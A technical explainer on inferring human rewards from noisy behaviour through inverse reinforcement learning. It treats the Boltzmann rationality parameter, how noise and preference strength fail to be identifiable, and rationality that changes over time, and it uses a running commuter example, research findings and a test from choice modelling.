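# Inferring rewards from people whose rationality changes over time

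## Inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour

Reward inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists do it when they use people's travel choices to estimate how much a shorter journey is worth to them. Roboticists do it when they want a machine to act as its user would like, without asking the user to write those wishes down as a formula. But people do not always do what serves their wishes, because they slip, hurry, misjudge and forget. Inferring wishes from behaviour therefore also requires an account of how behaviour departs from them.

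Suppose a commuter walks to work and, at the same junction each morning, turns either left onto a riverside path or right onto a main road. Over ten mornings, an observer sees her turn left seven times and right three times. If her preferences were fixed and she never made mistakes, she would have gone the same way every time, unless she liked both routes equally. The observer has to decide how strongly the seven left turns indicate that she prefers the riverside path, and how to explain the three right turns.

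### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. A state is the person's current circumstances (standing at the junction), an action is something she can do there (turning left), and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. A reward function describes what she wants by assigning a number to each state, action or outcome. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

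The value of an action also depends on where it leads. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the person can expect if she takes action a in state s and then continues in some specified way. Suppose the riverside path begins with a muddy stretch worth −1 and then passes a garden worth 3, while the road offers 0.7 immediately and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, turning left has a Q of −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, and turning right has a Q of 0.7. An observer who saw her turn left and considered only the first step would wrongly conclude that she likes mud.

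Q depends on how the person is assumed to carry on after the first action. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) distinguishes a Q that assumes perfect behaviour from then on from a Q that assumes the person keeps making the same kind of mistakes. The two can differ when a route leaves a lot of room for later mistakes.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell found that even when behaviour is optimal, many reward functions fit the same policy (a rule that gives the person's action, or the probability of each action, in every state). For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every way of walking to work is optimal.

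Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, responded by spreading probability over the candidates instead of picking one. The observer starts with a prior P(R), which states how plausible each reward function R is before any observation, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

The result is the posterior, the observer's belief about the reward function after seeing the choices. The factor P(choices | R) is the likelihood, and computing it requires a model of human error.

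### The Boltzmann choice model

The usual choice of likelihood is the Boltzmann model. A person who faces a set of options picks option a with probability

P(a | r, β) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ_b exp(β r(b)),

where r(a) is the value of the option and the sum runs over everything she could have picked. The rationality parameter β sets how closely her choices follow the values. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best option. Noise is high when β is low. Notation varies: Ramachandran and Amir write α for the same quantity, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls β a temperature, although the temperature in the physicist's sense is 1/β.

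With two options, the formula implies that the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two choice probabilities) equal β times the difference in value. For the commuter, that difference is 1. The table gives the probability that she takes the better route on any one morning. It also gives the posterior of an observer who considers only two reward functions, one where the river route is better by 1 and one where the road is better by 1, and who initially considers them equally likely.

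| β | Probability of taking the better route | Posterior for "river better" after 7 lefts and 3 rights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.9997 |

The last column comes from updating the odds in favour of the river after each turn. Each left turn multiplies the odds by exp(β) and each right turn divides them by exp(β), so seven lefts and three rights multiply them by exp(4β). The observer can therefore learn nothing, something, or nearly everything from the same ten mornings, depending on the β they assumed. The calculation assumes that the size of the value difference is known, because the observer can infer only its product with β from choices alone.

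For a sequence of actions, the observer puts Q in place of r and multiplies over the steps:

P(a_1, …, a_T | s_1, …, s_T, R, β) = Π_t exp(β Q(s_t, a_t)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s_t, b))

Some researchers instead treat a whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, as one option among all possible trajectories. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prefer the step-by-step version when chance affects what happens, because a person then can't choose her whole trajectory in advance.

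The same group reports that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at another convenient value. They simulated people with different values of β giving feedback in small grid worlds, then inferred the rewards with β set to 1, with β fitted to a few calibration tasks whose reward was known, and with the true β. When the feedback was very noisy, setting β to 1 led to much worse inferences than fitting it, which worked about as well as using the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. For example, if the commuter prefers the river by 1, a single right turn has probability 0.12 at β = 2 but only 0.007 at β = 5, so an observer who assumes 5 treats one slip as near proof that she prefers the road.

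Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the model also fits many kinds of human feedback besides routes and demonstrations, once the observer specifies the set of options the person chose from and a "grounding" that maps each option to a trajectory of the robot. When someone switches a robot off, her options were to switch it off or to do nothing. The first maps to the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, the second to the path the robot would have completed, and her choice is evidence that the first has the higher reward. Spoken instructions, physical corrections and answers to "which of these two do you prefer?" work in the same way. Jeon and colleagues caution that nobody sees the option set for demonstrations and corrections, and an observer who guesses it wrongly may infer the wrong reward.

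### Where the model comes from

The oldest derivation of the formula starts from a rule the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. The rule implies that each option has a positive weight and that people choose options with probability proportional to their weights. Writing the weight as exp(β r) gives the Boltzmann model. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out a flaw in the rule. If a second, nearly identical path opens on the other bank of the river, the formula at β = 2 cuts the road's share from 12% to 6%, although the commuter's preference between road and river has not changed.

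A second derivation uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. It chooses the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows, to avoid adding further assumptions. Ziebart and colleagues brought this approach to IRL in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), where they modelled driving and navigation from noisy records. Jeon and colleagues apply it to a person who "satisfices", or settles for an option that is good enough. Suppose she falls short of the best available reward by ε on average. Among all distributions with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. For the commuter, a shortfall of 0.12 corresponds to β = 2 and a shortfall of 0.38 to β = 0.5.

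The third derivation makes deciding itself costly. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from a person with default choice probabilities p₀ who pays for moving away from them. She picks the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p₀(x)),

where U(x) is the gain from option x. The first term is her expected gain and the second is the cost of deciding. The best compromise is p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(β U(x)), the Boltzmann rule with a default built in. Give the commuter an even default, a gain of 1 for the better route and β = 2. Choosing at random earns her 0.50, and always choosing correctly earns 1 less a deciding cost of 0.35, or 0.65. Taking the better route 88% of the time earns 0.72, which is the most she can get. On this account β measures the resources she can spend on a decision, and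 at β = 0 she falls back on her default, which is a coin toss only if the default was even.

### What a low β may stand for

An observer who fits a low β learns that a person's choices scatter around the best option under the model, but not why. The person may be careless, turning the wrong way while reading her phone even though she knows which route she prefers.

A person may instead lack the time or capacity to work out what is best. These errors need not be random. Cundy and Filan describe someone crossing a city who compares taking a taxi with walking but never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. She will make the same mistake every time, so an observer who expects only random errors may conclude that she enjoys taking taxis. The Boltzmann model describes such systematic errors poorly, though Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β still improved inference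 for several systematic biases.

The observer may also be missing information. Suppose the commuter's three right turns all fell on rainy days, when the river path floods, and the observer kept no record of the weather. Seven lefts in ten fit a β of about 0.85, even though she made no mistakes. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) based a robot controller on this interpretation in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their small quadcopter predicted that a person would walk straight to a known goal. When she swerved around a coffee spill that the robot's model did not include, her path looked irrational, so the estimate of β fell and the robot predicted a wider range of paths. For this reason, they call β "model confidence". *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020)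 applies the idea to learning rewards. At β = 0, a person's action is equally probable under every candidate reward, so observing it does not change the robot's belief about the reward.

These readings call for different remedies. A reminder might help a careless person, and more time might help an overburdened one, but the observer who ignored the rain needs a better model. The readings also give different reasons to expect β to change.

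### One β for every observation

Most applications treat β as constant over time. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the person's policy is stationary, meaning that it stays the same over time and does not depend on what she did or saw earlier. This lets them multiply the probabilities of separate choices using the same parameter for each. Cundy and Filan likewise describe the common model as having "a fixed parameter β". Even in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), where the person's estimate of the reward improves with experience, β stays constant.

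The mathematics does not require β to be constant. Jeon and colleagues already use a separate β for each piece of feedback when they combine different kinds, and an observer can do the same for each moment, replacing β with a noise path β_1, β_2, …, β_T. In the two-hypothesis example, a left turn on morning t then multiplies the odds for the river by exp(β_t), so a choice made at β = 2 carries four times the weight, in log-odds, of one made at β = 0.5. With a single β, every morning has the same weight. The derivations also give no reason to keep β constant. If β reflects the effort a person can spend on deciding, it should change with her time and energy.

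Practice is one common reason people's rationality changes. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a person who gets better at steering a robot while recording demonstrations, and an image labeller who understands the instructions only after working through some cases. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, warns that people may become more proficient between or within trials, which would violate the independence his calculation requires. He had not run his planned experiments, so he had no measurements of this effect.

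Fatigue, by contrast, makes people's choices less reliable over time. Someone who answers the first twenty questions of a long survey with care may click through the last twenty carelessly. An observer who assumes that β is constant can miss such a change. Suppose two commuters, both with a value difference of 1, choose between two routes on a hundred mornings. One spends the first fifty at β = 0.5 and the rest at β = 2, and the other does the reverse. Each will take the better route about 75 times. If the observer knows the value difference, they will estimate β at about 1.1 for both commuters, though neither ever chose at that level, and will miss that one improved while the other declined.

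Lapses of attention are shorter. A person chooses well, drifts off for a few decisions, and recovers. If the commuter chooses her route with β = 2 on eighteen mornings out of twenty and at random on the other two, she will take the better route 84% of the time on average. Fitting a constant β to that share gives about 1.7, which understates her reliability on the eighteen attentive mornings and greatly overstates it on the other two.

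## Why noise and strength of preference are hard to separate

The estimates of β for the improving and declining commuters assumed that the observer already knew the value difference between the routes. Usually the observer is trying to find out that difference.

Dividing one choice probability by the other cancels the sum in the Boltzmann formula and leaves only the product of β and the value difference:

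log [P(a) / P(b)] = β (r(a) − r(b)).

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the right-hand side unchanged. A commuter who prefers the river by 1 and chooses at β = 2 turns left, toward the river, on 88% of mornings, as does one who prefers it by 2 at β = 1 or by 4 at β = 0.5. Watching her for longer gives a more precise estimate of the 88% but doesn't help distinguish the three cases. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, found the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a careful player with little at stake and an erratic player with a lot at stake behave identically.

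Ratios between rewards can still be estimated, because β cancels. Suppose an economist fits travel choices and finds that β times the reward is −0.2 for each extra minute and −0.4 for each extra pound. The traveller then values a minute at 50 pence, whatever β is. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, adds the condition that neither time nor cost may be correlated with influences the economist left out.

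### What a moving β adds

If β changes from one period to the next while the reward stays fixed, the log-odds at time t are β_t Δ, where Δ is the value difference between the routes. Dividing by the log-odds at the start removes Δ and leaves β_t / β_1. Suppose the commuter is new to the area and takes the river path on 62% of mornings in spring and 88% in autumn. Her log-odds rise from 0.5 to 2, so β has quadrupled. But β may have risen from 0.5 to 2 with a value difference of 1, or from 5 to 20 with a difference of 0.1.

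*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) proves that if several people share one reward function and all answer the same comparison, an observer can recover each person's rationality parameter β up to one common scale. The same algebra applies to one person answering the same comparison at different times.

The ratio can be identified only if she prefers one route to the other and the observer sees many choices at each noise level. If she likes both routes equally, she splits her mornings evenly at every β, so the observer learns nothing about her reliability. The observer needs many choices because a single turn is not enough to estimate the log-odds. If β can change every morning and she makes only one turn each morning, even an endless record does not determine how β changed without further assumptions.

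The reward must also stay fixed. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a lemma showing that some time-varying reward can explain any time-varying policy that gives every action a positive probability, even if the noise level never changes. An observer who lets the reward vary freely therefore never needs to assume that the noise changes, and telling a change in reward from a change in noise takes evidence beyond one pair of routes.

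### Ways to fix the scale

An observer can settle the scale by convention. The table describes the same spring and autumn in four ways.

| What the observer fixes | β in spring | β in autumn | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value difference at 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Spring β at 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Autumn β at 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| β at 1 in both seasons | 1 | 1 | 0.5, then 2 |

In the first three rows β quadruples, and only the units differ. The last row differs in substance because it holds her reliability constant, so her growing skill appears as a growing preference for the river.

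When the reward has many components, researchers can fix the length of its weight vector (its norm), much as they would fix the value difference in the simpler case. Virk and colleagues first estimate the weights multiplied by β, then use the assumed length to separate β from the weights. In a simulated game with eight reward features, they tried assumed lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times it. Assuming double the true length halves the estimated β, but they recovered the relative sizes of the weights about equally well across the whole range.

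An observer who compares people after fixing the norm of everyone's reward at 1 assumes that they all care equally much overall, so a person with little at stake appears erratic. The norm also depends on which features the observer lists and on their units. For example, it changes if walking time is measured in hours instead of minutes.

Fixing β at one moment expresses the reward in units of the person's noise at that moment. Two people's rewards are then comparable only if both people were equally reliable at the moment chosen. Sampling error at that moment also affects the estimates of β at other times. If the observer sets β to 1 in spring and has twenty mornings of data from that season, twelve left turns in spring imply an autumn β of 4.9, while thirteen imply 3.2. Fixing β in a period with many observed choices is therefore safer.

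The calibration tasks of Ghosal and colleagues avoid the convention, because the observer knows the reward in those tasks and can estimate β in its units. This assumes that the person adopts the reward she was given and is as reliable in the real task as in calibration. If she improves during calibration or tires after it, the estimate will not match her β in the real task.

An observer who only wants to send the commuter along her favourite route doesn't need to know the scale of her reward, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which option is best. The scale matters when someone weighs her gain against another person's, or against the resources a robot would use to help her.

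### Why some noise helps

A commuter who never made mistakes would take the river route every morning whether she preferred it by 1 or by 100, so her choices would show only which route she preferred. A noisy commuter makes fewer mistakes the larger the difference between the routes. At β = 1, she takes the better route 73% of the time when it is better by 1, 88% when by 2 and 95% when by 3.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) makes this precise with a choice between one option worth θ, a whole number from 1 up to some limit, and another worth 0. A perfect chooser always takes the first option, so her policy carries no information about θ. A Boltzmann chooser takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so her policy determines θ exactly.

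The proof assumes that the observer knows both β and her exact choice probabilities. At β = 10 and θ = 1 she errs about once in 22,000 choices, so in practice an observer can measure the noise only if it is moderate. Noise can still help when the record is short. In simulated decision problems with ten states and 64 candidate rewards, Chan and colleagues inferred the reward more accurately from thirty steps of Boltzmann behaviour, at the best β they tried, than from thirty steps of perfect behaviour.

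Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reach the same conclusion for answers to "which of these two do you prefer?". An observer can learn only the order of someone's preferences from noiseless answers, but can also learn the sizes of the value differences from Boltzmann answers. The researchers point out that learning these sizes relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. If β is also unknown, the observer learns only how large one value difference is relative to another.

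*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) simulates 21 teachers whose reliability, β, is spread evenly from 0 to 4. An algorithm that is given each β selects which teacher to query. It first queries teachers with high β to find which option is better, then teachers with lower β to measure by how much. This worked better than always querying the most reliable teacher. By the same reasoning, a person's choices in her less reliable hours can add information about the strength of her preferences that choices in her best hours do not, provided the observer knows which hours were which.

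A wrong model of a person's errors can make inferences about their rewards less accurate. Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and had an observer model them as Boltzmann choosers with β = 10. The resulting inferences were sometimes worse than keeping the prior. Observers that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount of it often still did better than those that assumed Boltzmann noise.

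### Three models of a noisy plan

When a person makes a sequence of choices, the observer must decide how she expects to behave later. Suppose the river path leads to a clearing with four unmarked tracks. One goes to a garden worth 3, and the others go to dead ends worth 0. The road is a single route worth 2. Later rewards are not discounted.

Three models are in common use:

- **Softmax over optimal values.** At the junction she values the river path at 3, as though she were certain to find the garden. β affects how reliably she acts on this value but not the value itself.
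- **Softmax over the values of her own noisy policy.** She values the river path at what she will get on average, mistakes included. Chan and colleagues use this model.
- **Maximum causal entropy.** She receives a bonus, weighted by 1/β, for keeping her choices spread out at every step. The value of a state is then (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a)), which is higher than the value of the best option whenever there is more than one.

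| Model | Value of the river path at β = 0.5 | Probability of turning left at β = 0.5 | Probability of turning left at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal values | 3 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Own noisy policy | 1.80 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 4.02 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

At β = 2, the observer's choice of model makes little difference. At β = 0.5, a commuter who allows for her own mistakes expects to miss the garden 40% of the time, so she favours the road. Under maximum causal entropy, she is drawn to the tracks because there are four of them, even though three lead nowhere. As β approaches 0 in that model, she turns left 80% of the time, because four of the five complete routes start that way.

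Doubling the rewards and halving β still leaves her choice probabilities unchanged in all three models, so watching a whole walk does not reveal the scale of the rewards. But the simple rule for relative noise no longer always holds. When β rises from 0.5 to 2, the log-odds at the junction quadruple under optimal values. They only double under maximum causal entropy, and they go from −0.10 to 1.96 if she allows for her own noise. The observer can still work out the ratio of the two β values from her choices in the clearing. Nothing follows those choices, so all three models give log-odds of 3β for the garden against any one dead end.

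If β changes during the walk, her choices also depend on whether she foresees the change. Suppose she is alert at the junction, with β = 2, and tired by the time she reaches the clearing, with β = 0.5. She turns left only 40% of the time if she plans for her tiredness, but 88% of the time if she expects to stay alert. In the second case, an observer who knows both values of β but wrongly assumes she foresees her tiredness would overestimate the garden's value, at about 4.1 instead of 3. This problem does not arise when β is constant. It also does not arise under optimal values, but using them assumes that she ignores all her future mistakes.

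### Rewards that a known β leaves indistinguishable

Even an observer who knows β exactly cannot always recover the reward. The log-odds depend on differences in Q between actions available in the same state, so any change that raises or lowers all of them equally leaves no trace. Potential shaping is a change of this kind. It takes an arbitrary function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states where the walk ends, and replaces the reward R by

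R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state she reaches. The extra terms along a route cancel except for the one at its start, which every action there shares.

In the earlier example, a muddy path worth −1 leads to a garden worth 3, the road is worth 0.7, and γ = 0.9. If Φ is 2 on the riverside path just after the mud and 0 everywhere else, the mud becomes worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 and the garden 3 − 2 = 1. Turning left still has a Q of 1.7, so the commuter behaves exactly as before, even though she dislikes mud under the original reward function and enjoys it under the new one.

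Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a known β, behavior under either softmax over optimal values or maximum causal entropy determines the reward up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between chance outcomes that keep the average the same. For example, if a path turns out to be muddy half the time, a reward of −2 on muddy days and 0 on dry days has the same average as a reward of −1 every day, and a walker acts identically under both. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that potential shaping is the only ambiguity left when rewards depend only on the state and the action. Knowing β at every moment would not remove this ambiguity, because potential shaping leaves the choice probabilities unchanged at every β.

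The ambiguity matters more if the observer will use the inferred reward in new surroundings. While the surroundings stay the same, the best routes are the same under every shaped reward as under the original. But suppose the council closes the garden, so the river path ends after the mud. An observer using the shaped reward would value turning left at 0.8 and expect her to keep doing it. Under the original reward, turning left is worth −1, so she would take the road. Her choice would therefore distinguish the two rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the general result that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different transition rules identifies the reward up to a constant. According to Skalse and colleagues, comparisons can also determine the reward of everything that can happen, if a person with known β compares stretches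 of route of every length, down to single steps.

### When the form of the errors is unknown

So far we have assumed the observer knows that the person's errors follow the Boltzmann model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and errors. The observer knows her policy perfectly and wants to split it into p and R.

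Their argument starts from the premise that behaviour constrains only the combination of planner and reward function. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. An obvious reply is that nobody takes such planners seriously, and that an observer should prefer simple explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. One pairs the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another pairs a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever she does. Both need little more than a description of her policy, and no explanation can be much shorter, since every explanation has to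 generate the policy. They acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but they argue that reasonable languages express the absurd constructions briefly.

The sign of the rewards is also hard to infer. If we reverse every reward and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever rewards it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. A simplicity prior therefore does little to distinguish someone who competently seeks the garden from someone who hates gardens and always fails to avoid them.

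The last premise, a conjecture, is that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. People disagree about this between cultures and even with themselves. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a sensible explanation may be complex and still be the shortest one for her behaviour, if her brain contains something like goals and a fallible process for pursuing them. A similar argument would also count against finding the laws of physics by looking for simple ones, since "events just happen as they happen" is a short addition to a list of events. These objections are weaker against the reversal of signs, which needs only two explanations of nearly equal length.

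They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which cannot be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, denies that this amounts to general scepticism. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for an algorithm to start interpreting psychology papers and fiction, and to learn the rest from them. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for the labels to generalise. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggests also using what people approve of, since they often disapprove of their own actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes learning from a single stream of data, and approval would add a second source of evidence, though Martin accepts that some labelling would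 still be necessary.

### A noise path without limits

Leaving the noise path unrestricted creates a small version of the same problem. The Boltzmann model limits the planner to one number at each moment, β_t, but if β_t can be negative, the sign of the reward can't be inferred from choices. At β = −2, the commuter takes the worse route 88% of the time. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β_t leaves her log-odds unchanged. If her share of river trips rises from 62% to 88%, she could prefer the river with β rising from 0.5 to 2, or prefer the road with β falling from −0.5 to −2, and both explanations fit equally well.

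The problem is worse when she makes only one choice each morning, as in the record of seven left turns and three right turns. If she prefers the river, a large positive β on the seven mornings and a large negative β on the other three make the record almost certain. If she prefers the road, swapping the signs does the same, so the record no longer favours either hypothesis. With three or more routes and many choices at each noise level, the observer could still infer the relative sizes of the value differences, because β_t multiplies them all equally, but could not tell her ranking of the routes from its reverse.

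Requiring β_t ≥ 0 restores the direction of the person's preference. This assumes that she never systematically chooses the worse option, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense because her choices cannot confirm it. The assumption is occasionally false, since someone who reads a swapped signpost, or who mistakes 1 for the top mark on a questionnaire, will reliably choose what she does not want. An observer restricted to β_t ≥ 0 can then do no better than treat her choices as random.

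Under this restriction, if the person prefers the river, the best-fitting path sets β = 0 on only three mornings and gives the record a probability of 1/8. If the person prefers the road, it sets β = 0 on seven mornings, and the probability is 1/128. The record therefore favors the river by 16 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 when the observer fits the best constant β ≥ 0 under each hypothesis. The ratio is so much higher with a free path because every morning that agrees with a hypothesis is treated as free of error and every other morning as a coin toss. The observer therefore also needs a prior on how large β can get and how quickly it can change.

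## Telling changing noise from other changes in behaviour

Suppose the commuter takes the river path on 88% of mornings in spring and 73% in autumn. She may have become less reliable, or she may like the river less. Her log-odds fall from 2 to 1, but they depend only on the product of β and the value difference, so this one choice cannot show which of the two has halved. Watching a second choice can help, because a change in β affects every comparison she makes, while many other changes affect only some.

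### One factor for every comparison

At lunchtime she also chooses between two cafés. In spring she goes to her favourite on 73% of days, which gives log-odds of 1. If β halves by autumn and her preferences stay the same, the log-odds for both choices halve, so she takes the river on 73% of mornings (log-odds 1) and goes to her favourite café on 62% of days (log-odds 0.5). Suppose instead that in autumn she takes the river on 73% of mornings but still goes to her favourite café on 73% of days. The mornings then fit a β half as large as in spring, while the lunchtimes fit an unchanged β. No single β fits both, so something other than her overall noise level must have changed.

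More generally, while the reward stays fixed, each of her log-odds in autumn equals its spring value times the autumn β divided by the spring β. The ratio between any two log-odds stays constant, and no preference changes direction as long as β is positive. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the same pattern across consumers, where the weights on all attributes of a product scale up or down together if people differ only in how randomly they choose.

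A common factor does not prove that noise changed, because both log-odds would also halve if she came to care half as much about every route and every café. The lack of a common factor does not prove that her preferences changed either, because the test assumes Boltzmann noise in both seasons. Suppose that in autumn she chooses as carefully as in spring half of the time and at random the other half. Her log-odds would then be 0.80 and 0.47, with a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2, even though her preferences are the same. The observer should also use choices that lead to no further choices, because under two of the three planning models described earlier, log-odds at an early junction do not grow in proportion to β.

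### Testing for a common factor

Observed shares vary by chance, so two log-odds will rarely shrink by exactly the same factor. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, showed market researchers how to allow for this. They used the multinomial logit model, which is the Boltzmann model with each option's value written as a weighted sum of attributes such as price and journey time. Fitting it gives one coefficient per attribute, equal to β times that attribute's weight. Two groups with the same tastes but different noise levels therefore produce coefficients of different sizes. According to Sawtooth Software, which sells survey tools, analysts used to compare groups by testing whether all the coefficients were equal, until Louviere and Swait pointed out that a difference in noise could distort the result.

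Their procedure has two steps:

1. **Equal tastes.** The analyst fits the two data sets separately and records the log-likelihoods L₁ and L₂, the logarithms of the probability of each data set under its fitted model. The analyst then fits both together, using one set of K coefficients and a free factor μ that multiplies all of them in the second data set. This gives L_μ. If tastes are equal, the statistic −2(L_μ − L₁ − L₂) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, because the separate fits use 2K numbers and the joint fit uses K + 1. A large value means that tastes differ, and the analyst stops there.
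2. **Equal noise.** Otherwise, the analyst fits both data sets with μ fixed at 1, which gives L_P, and computes −2(L_P − L_μ), with one degree of freedom. A large value means that the noise levels differ, and μ estimates the second β as a fraction of the first.

The commuter's case has two coefficients, one for each comparison, so a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level in either step. The table assumes a hundred choices of each kind in each season, with 88 river trips and 73 visits to the favourite café in spring.

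| Autumn choices out of 100 (river, favourite café) | Step 1 statistic | Step 2 statistic | Estimated μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 and 62 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 0.50 |
| 73 and 73 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 0.65 |

In the first row, the analyst correctly concludes that β halved. In the second row, no common factor fits the true log-odds, but the first statistic is too small to reveal this. The analyst therefore accepts that tastes are equal, then finds a significant difference in noise and wrongly reports that β fell by about a third. It can take more data to identify the kind of change than to detect that behaviour changed. With 150 choices of each kind in each season, the same shares would give a first statistic of 4.1, and the analyst would stop at step 1.

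### Changed wants

An observer who suspects that a person's wants have changed can model the change directly. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, did this for mice. They treat the reward as a mixture of K "goal maps", each of which assigns a fixed number to every place:

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} u_k(s),

where u_k(s) is the value of place s on map k, and α_{k,t} is the weight of that map at time t. Each weight follows a random walk: it equals its previous value plus a small random step. Wants can therefore drift but rarely jump. The mouse follows the maximum causal entropy rule and plans at every moment as though its current reward would last.

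The model has no separate β because the size of the weights already sets how noisy the choices are. A change in noise would therefore scale all the weights by the same factor, and the observer can apply the common-factor test to them.

The mice came from an earlier experiment in which two groups of ten moved freely through a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could find water at the end of one branch. Ashwood and colleagues selected about 200 similar runs from each group, fitted the model to 80% of them and tested it on the rest. For the thirsty mice, they found one map that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded the way home. The weight on the water map started high and fell while the weight on the home map rose, and after about six seconds home was more rewarding than the water port. For the other group, they found a home map and an "explore"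 map, which rewarded many places in the maze and penalised staying at the entrance.

In the thirsty mice, one weight rose while the other fell, so a change in noise alone can't explain the result. The model also predicted the held-out runs much better than two methods with a fixed reward. But those methods also fixed the noise level, so the comparison doesn't show how much a changing β alone would have improved the predictions. All runs share the same weights at each time since the mouse entered the maze, so the result describes only changes within a run, not how a mouse changed over the night.

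What an animal seems to want depends on how the observer describes its situation. A mouse may always follow the same rule of drinking when thirsty and then going home. If the model included thirst in the state, the reward could stay fixed while behaviour changed. An experimenter could check this by making the mouse thirsty again and seeing whether the estimated reward weight on water recovers.

Wants that fade evenly are harder to detect. If tiredness made water, home and exploration all matter half as much, every weight would halve, just as if β had halved. To tell the two apart, an observer needs a task with a known reward, such as the calibration tasks of Ghosal and colleagues, repeated at each stage. The commuter, for example, could earn a fixed sum for each correct answer in a simple puzzle, once in spring and once in autumn. If she makes more mistakes in autumn, her noise has probably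 risen, but if she does as well as before, she has probably lost interest in the routes and cafés. The test relies on the usual assumptions of calibration and on the money mattering to her as much as it did in spring.

### Present bias

People can also reverse their plans while their reward function and noise level stay the same. A person with present bias gives extra weight to immediate rewards. This is commonly modelled with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives after a delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly delay matters. With k = 1 and delays in days, someone offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow takes the $100, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, she switches to the $100. Exponential discounting, which earlier sections use with discount factor γ, never produces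 this reversal.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16, the later benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to a person deciding whether to buy, so she prefers to buy. Once she has the membership, exercising and getting the benefits is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

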